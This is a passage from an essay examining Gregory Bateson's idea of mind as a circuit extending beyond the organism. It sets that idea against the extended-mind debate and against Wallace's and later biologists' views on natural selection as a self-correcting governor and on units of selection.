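Philosophers later argued about a very similar question, apparently without drawing on Bateson. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) proposed that a process outside the head counts as thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head. Their example was the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about 300 milliseconds to turn a shape on the screen, including the time to select the button, and about 1,000 milliseconds to turn it in their imagination.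 They often turn shapes on the screen to find out whether they fit, and Clark and Chalmers count this as part of the players' thinking.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, 53rd Street, and goes there. They say that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as someone with a good memory would have. Their main conditions are that he consults the notebook constantly, can get at it easily and trusts what he finds there.

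Clark and Chalmers do not cite Bateson. They cite work on robots and child development, and the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied how people share thinking with instruments and with one another. Their position also differs from Bateson's, because they require the notebook to be a constant in Otto's life and count it as part of his mind even while he isn't using it. For Bateson, even a borrowed axe belongs to the circuit, but only while someone is felling a tree with it.

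In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa attack the idea of the extended mind with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of inferring that a thing is part of a mind from the claim that it interacts with one. They point out that the nerves that make a muscle contract interact closely with the muscle but are not part of it.

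In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark replies that he never thought the pencil could think, and that a single neuron in a monkey's visual system doesn't think either, though it belongs to a system that does. Bateson had made nearly the same point in *Mind and Nature*, writing that a toy locomotive may become part of a mental system that includes the child playing with it, without becoming a "thinking subsystem". The example of the muscle doesn't harm Bateson's view, because he said that the man and the stick are both parts of a circuit, not that the stick is part of the man.

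Shapiro (2009), in *Review of F. Adams, K. Aizawa, The bounds of cognition*, points to a distinction that causes more difficulty. A cognitive system might extend beyond the head even though cognition does not. A heating system, for instance, includes radiators, but only its thermostat responds to the temperature of the room. Similarly, the stick could be part of the system that gets the blind man down the street while all the thinking happens in his brain.

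Settling this requires a criterion for what makes a process cognitive. Adams and Aizawa propose that it must involve content that does not depend on convention. The word "museum" in Otto's notebook has its meaning only because English speakers use it that way, but Adams and Aizawa think a thought about the museum does not get its meaning from convention. They add that brains process information on different principles from notebooks and other tools. Piredda (2017) notes in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* that they accept that cognition could extend into such objects but deny that it does.

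Clark answers the point about convention by imagining Martians who store exact images of pages they have seen in their brains and read them later. These images contain only conventional writing, yet most people would count them as part of the Martians' minds. The example shows that part of a mind can hold conventional symbols if the rest of the system supplies the understanding. It doesn't settle whether a notebook works enough like a brain's memory to count as part of a mind.

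Bateson's six conditions for a mental process don't require the kind of content that Adams and Aizawa want. Under his conditions, the man, stick and street make up a mental system because they form a self-correcting circuit that runs on differences. For Adams and Aizawa, the stick only gives the brain something to think about. Bateson better explains what keeps the man on the pavement, since the taps are as necessary as the nerves. But his conditions don't distinguish working out a sum from keeping an engine at a steady speed, and Adams and Aizawa are right to want an account that does.

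### Consciousness

Bateson did not try to explain why some of what happens in these circuits is conscious. In *Mind and Nature*, he observed that people are conscious of what they see but not of the processes by which they see it. He suspected that consciousness was connected with logical types, but knew of no material that linked it to simpler phenomena. Clark and Chalmers are similarly cautious, allowing that experiences may depend only on what happens inside the head even if beliefs do not.

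This gap matters much more for the larger Mind, which Bateson compares to God, than for the axe or the stick, where the question is how the man corrects his next movement. A forest could meet all six of Bateson's conditions without being aware of anything, whereas most people who pray to God suppose that someone is listening.

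## Natural selection as a governor and the unit of survival

Bateson argued that an organism survives or perishes together with its environment, and that this combination is also the unit of mind. He thought Darwinian theory contained "a very great error" because it used a smaller unit of survival, such as the breeding individual, the family line or the subspecies.

Bateson argued that organisms that choose their adaptations only for their own survival end up destroying their environment. He said the previous hundred years had shown this, though he gave no example. He reasoned that an organism that destroys its environment also destroys itself, and concluded that the unit of survival is "a flexible organism-in-its-environment".

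The word "flexible" reflects a correction that population geneticists had already made. They had found that the members of a wild population differ widely in their genes, so some may already suit future conditions. Bateson called this variety half of a trial-and-error system, and he thought the artificially uniform populations of domestic animals and plants were scarcely fit to survive. He wanted to add the environment to the unit of survival, and it also has to be flexible, like a pasture that regrows after grazing.

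The premise about self-interested adaptation is too strong as a general rule. Antelopes do nothing to look after the grass, yet grassland can last for thousands of years because hunger, disease and lions limit the herds. In *Mind and Nature* (1979), Bateson made the more careful claim that a species may be so well adapted that it overgrazes and destroys its own niche. The other premise holds for a species with nowhere else to go, but not for locusts, which can strip a field and fly to another.

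Even if both premises are true, they show only that an organism depends on its environment. Suppose a lion catches the slower of two antelopes on the same savannah. Both antelopes would starve if the grass failed, but the grass can't explain why only one died, because they shared it. In Bateson's terms, the difference that made a difference was in their speed.

### The same unit as the unit of mind

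After describing mind as a circuit, Bateson returned to evolution and said that the two pictures were "precisely the same", an identity he called the most important generalization he had to offer that night. In both cases, he drew the boundary to include the completed pathways outside the organism, and he did this at every level, from DNA in a cell to a cell in a body and a body in its environment.

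The two units rarely coincide literally. A man felling a tree forms a circuit with his axe and the tree for perhaps an afternoon, while his survival depends on food, water and other people throughout his life. The two units share the rule for drawing the boundary.

Bateson made a better case for the identity in *Mind and Nature*, where he described evolution and thought as processes that each combine a random source of new possibilities with a way of selecting among them. In evolution, mutation and the reshuffling of genes supply the possibilities, and natural selection keeps some of them. In thought, preference or reinforcement selects among them. This comparison is easier to defend because it doesn't require a mind and an evolving population to have the same boundary.

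Bateson thought the skin was a sensible boundary for an ecologist who measures the energy and materials an animal uses, since they enter and leave there. But an ecologist who studies information has to include the pathways outside the skin. Bateson added that including them changes the meaning of survival, because ideas can outlast the body they came from. Socrates's body is dead, but much of him "still lives" in what people now think.

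### The forecast of disaster

Early in the lecture, Bateson said that the destruction of the environment could easily reach its logical extreme within twenty years. Near the end, he said that if people went on thinking in the old way, "we may have twenty or thirty years" before that thinking destroyed them. He expected the cause to be either "the toxic by-products of your own hate" or overpopulation and overgrazing. He also said that nobody knew how long people had before a disaster worse than the destruction of any group of nations.

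That period ended in 2000 without such a disaster. The world's population had grown from about 3.7 billion in 1970 to about 6.1 billion, and people were living longer on average. Bateson hedged his forecast with "may", so it was not strictly refuted, but his dates were a poor guide.

People also don't seem to have escaped because they learned to think as Bateson recommended. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, for instance, governments agreed to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They could do this on ordinary scientific evidence, without first changing their idea of the self.

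Some smaller disasters fit his argument. In 1992 Canada closed its cod fishery off Newfoundland after overfishing reduced the stock to a tiny fraction of its former size. Thousands of people lost their livelihoods, though they could turn to other work. A species that had exhausted the whole planet would have no such alternative, so the failed predictions of when disaster would come don't refute the longer-term worry.

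### What Wallace compared to a steam engine

Bateson did not mention Alfred Russel Wallace in the lecture. He discussed Wallace's comparison of natural selection to a governor in a London talk on conscious purpose, which he reprinted in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*. The book misdates the talk to August 1968. The venue's history, Roundhouse's *The Dialectics of Liberation*, dates the congress where he gave it to 15–30 July 1967, and an archive listing, Villon Films' *Dialectics Of Liberation*, dates the talk itself to 17 July.

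Bateson told the congress that Wallace had "proposed the first cybernetic model" and that natural selection "acts primarily to keep the species unvarying". In *Mind and Nature*, he added that cybernetics might have begun a hundred years earlier if Wallace rather than Darwin had set the direction of evolutionary theory.

In the London talk, Bateson misquoted Wallace. Wallace had compared natural selection to "the centrifugal governor of the steam engine", but Bateson quoted only "the steam engine", which would not be self-correcting without a governor. This was probably a copying error, since Bateson went straight on to explain the governor, and he restored the words in *Mind and Nature*. By then he was also less enthusiastic about the comparison. He called the model "quasi-cybernetic" and the physical metaphor inappropriate to living things, and he listed Lamarck and James Watt as earlier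 discoverers of self-correction.

Wallace wrote *On the Tendency of Varieties to Depart Indefinitely From the Original Type* on the Indonesian island of Ternate in February 1858 and sent it to Darwin. He was answering naturalists who thought that species were permanent. They pointed out that domestic varieties often return to the parent form when left to themselves. Wallace replied that domestic animals are a poor guide because people feed and protect them, so features that would be fatal in the wild do them no harm.

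Wallace argued that wild animals live under constant pressure. He calculated that one pair of birds, raising four young four times, would have nearly ten million descendants after fifteen years if nothing checked their increase. He later corrected this to more than two thousand million. Since bird populations do not grow like this, a vast number must die every year, and the weakest die first. A variety that is slightly better at finding food or escaping enemies will eventually outnumber its parent species. In a severe drought, it may be the only one left, and it can then give rise to further varieties.

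Wallace mentions the governor near the end of the essay, where he explains why a weakness in one organ so often goes with a strength in another. Birds with weak feet have powerful wings, and animals without defensive weapons can run fast. An animal with an uncompensated weakness would struggle at once and soon die out, so no such weakness could become large.

This is a corrective process, so Bateson had some basis for his reading. In a comment published with Wallace's essay online, John Reiss of Humboldt State University accepts that reading and finds no real parallel to the governor in Darwin's thinking. But in the next paragraph of the essay, Wallace concluded that varieties move further and further from the original type, with "no reason to assign any definite limits". This is also the claim in his title, and it is hard to reconcile with a theory that selection mainly keeps species the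 same.

Wallace's account of bird numbers resembles a governor more closely than his account of wings and feet. More birds mean less food for each, so fewer survive to breed. An increase in numbers therefore leads to a decrease, just as a governor slows a steam engine that runs too fast. Selection on wings and feet works less directly. A bird with weak wings dies rather than growing stronger ones, so the correction appears only in the average of the next generation.

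The essay also does not support Bateson's unit of survival. Peter Bowler, a historian of science, argues in another comment on the page that Wallace was thinking mainly of competition between varieties, meaning local populations or subspecies. If so, Wallace used one of the units that Bateson called an error. Wallace mentions that locusts destroy vegetation, but he treats this as a danger to other species, not to the locusts themselves.

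### How correction can produce change

The same corrective rule can keep a species stable or change it. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a bird species' average beak length moves halfway towards the best length for its food in each generation. If the best length is 10 millimetres and the average starts at 12, it falls to 11, then 10.5, and would keep approaching 10. If the food changes at that point so that the best length becomes 14, the average rises to 12.25, then 13.125.

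In symbols, the next average is x + ½(b − x), where x is the present average and b is the best length. The rule always reduces the gap between them, but it sets no limit on how far the beak can change. If the best length rose by 1 millimetre every generation, the beak would soon grow by almost 1 millimetre a generation too, and stay about 1 millimetre behind.

Wallace came to a similar view. Smith (2021), in *Wallace on the Balance of Nature*, quotes him as saying in 1889 that natural selection preserves the existing balance while conditions stay the same, and in 1908 that the causes that keep a species adjusted to its environment will also adjust it to a new one. Bateson's statement that selection keeps species unvarying therefore fits Wallace's theory only while conditions stay the same.

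Bateson gave a better formulation in the London talk, where he added that selection can also hold steady something more general than any one trait, the "complex variable which we call 'survival'". Elsewhere in *Steps*, he pointed out that a governor keeps an engine's speed constant by altering the fuel supply. On this view, the beak corresponds to the fuel and the bird's fit with its food to the speed, so the beak changes to keep the fit roughly the same.

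The example doesn't explain why the best beak length changes or where new kinds of beak come from. Charles H. Smith of Western Kentucky University, who edits Wallace's writings, thinks these gaps are serious. In *Wallace's Unfinished Business* (2004), he accepts that selection is conservative, but argues that negative feedback alone cannot explain novelty and that novelty comes from breaking away from such feedback.

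Smith thinks Bateson could have found help in *The Second Cybernetics*, a paper by the systems theorist Magoroh Maruyama. Maruyama (1963) observed that cybernetics had concentrated on systems that counteract deviations, such as thermostats, and had paid less attention to systems that amplify them. In an amplifying system, a small deviation leads to a larger one, as in an engine with a wrongly connected governor.

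Smith proposes that dispersal is the amplifying part of evolution. On this view, existing adaptations sustain a population and allow it to enter new surroundings. Members that do so meet different food and neighbours, and selection produces new adaptations. Smith (2005), in *Alfred Russel Wallace, past and future*, adds that populations should spread most easily to places where water and other basic resources are available at a favourable rate, because living there requires less specialized adaptation. Smith built an index of these conditions from soil moisture and temperature, and reports some evidence that the shapes of populations' ranges follow it.

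Dispersal amplifies change only if each move makes a further move more likely. For example, a plant might spread onto drier ground, evolve to tolerate drought, and then be able to spread onto still drier ground. Dispersal would not amplify change in a population that moved into a well-watered valley and stayed there.

Smith is also a little unfair to Bateson, who had an account of both amplification and novelty, although he didn't connect either to Wallace's governor. Shortly after quoting Wallace in the London talk, Bateson said that all important physiological or social change involves some slipping along an exponential curve. If someone killed the thrushes in a wood, for instance, parts of the wood's balance would run along such curves until they reached a new stopping place. In *Mind and Nature*, he agreed with the cybernetician Ross Ashby that a system can produce something new only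 if it contains a source of randomness.

Correction and amplification can occur together. Suppose antelopes and the cats that hunt them both run at 50 kilometres an hour, and the best speed for each is 2 kilometres an hour faster than the other's. If each species moves halfway to its best speed each generation, both reach 51, then 52, then 53, until their bodies can go no faster. Each species is correcting a shortfall, but its correction raises the best speed for the other. A biologist who left out the cats could not explain why the antelopes kept getting faster, so Bateson was right that the explanation has to include the part of the circuit outside the organism.

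### Whether an organism and its environment reproduce

That circuit is not necessarily a unit of selection. In a 1970 paper, the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that units of selection must vary, differ in how many offspring they leave, and have offspring that tend to resemble them. Antelopes meet these conditions, but an antelope together with its savannah doesn't, because a birth adds a new antelope without adding a new savannah.

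This matters because selection among individuals can ruin the environment they share. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten goats live on one pasture. A goat that eats more than usual gains 1 unit of food, but it damages the pasture so that the herd loses 2 units, or 0.2 for each goat. The greedy goat is 0.8 better off while each of the others loses 0.2, so if its appetite is hereditary, the trait will spread. Once all ten goats have it, each gains 1 unit but loses 2, and so is 1 unit worse off than if none of them had it.

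If selection acted mainly on a herd together with its pasture, it would tend to prevent overgrazing. That could happen if many herds lived on separate pastures, and the thriving herds founded new ones faster than greedy goats spread within each herd. On a single pasture, nothing stops the greedy goats from spreading. Bateson's warning about destroyed environments therefore makes more sense if the usual Darwinian unit of survival is correct than if his own is.

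One reply on Bateson's behalf comes from niche construction, the study of how organisms change their environments and so change the selection that acts on them and their descendants. The usual example is a beaver's dam, which makes a pond. Young beavers inherit the pond as well as their genes and grow up beside it, and selection then favours beavers that live well in and around still water. In *The Evolution of Selection*, Krakauer introduces a 1996 paper on niche construction by John Odling-Smee and colleagues, and he opens the introduction with Wallace's sentence about the governor.

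This partly answers the objection, since some of the environment does pass from parents to offspring. But a pond may also pass to unrelated beavers, and it can silt up while the family that built it thrives elsewhere. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Richard Dawkins treated the dam as an effect of the beaver's genes, much like its teeth, and kept the gene as the unit of selection. Niche construction is a good reason to include the pond in explanations of how beavers evolved, but it doesn't show that selection acts on beaver and pond as a unit.

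Another reply is that Bateson used "survival" to mean lasting, which does not require reproduction. In a note to *Mind and Nature*, he defined survival as keeping a steady state through successive generations, or as avoiding the death of "the largest system about which we can care". He saw that lasting was not enough by itself, because granite has outlasted every species. Rocks last by resisting change, while living things correct changes or adapt to them. A unit of survival in this sense has to be a self-correcting circuit, which fits his claim that it is also a unit of mind.

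This reading avoids the objection about reproduction, but it weakens his criticism of Darwinian theory. Darwin and Wallace wanted to know why some varieties replace others, and a smaller unit suits that question. Bateson asked what must last for the things people care about to last. The answer may well be a whole ecosystem, but natural selection will not necessarily preserve it. His definition also depends on who cares. In the same note, he remarked that the loss of the dinosaurs hardly mattered on the scale of the galaxy, "but this is no comfort to them".
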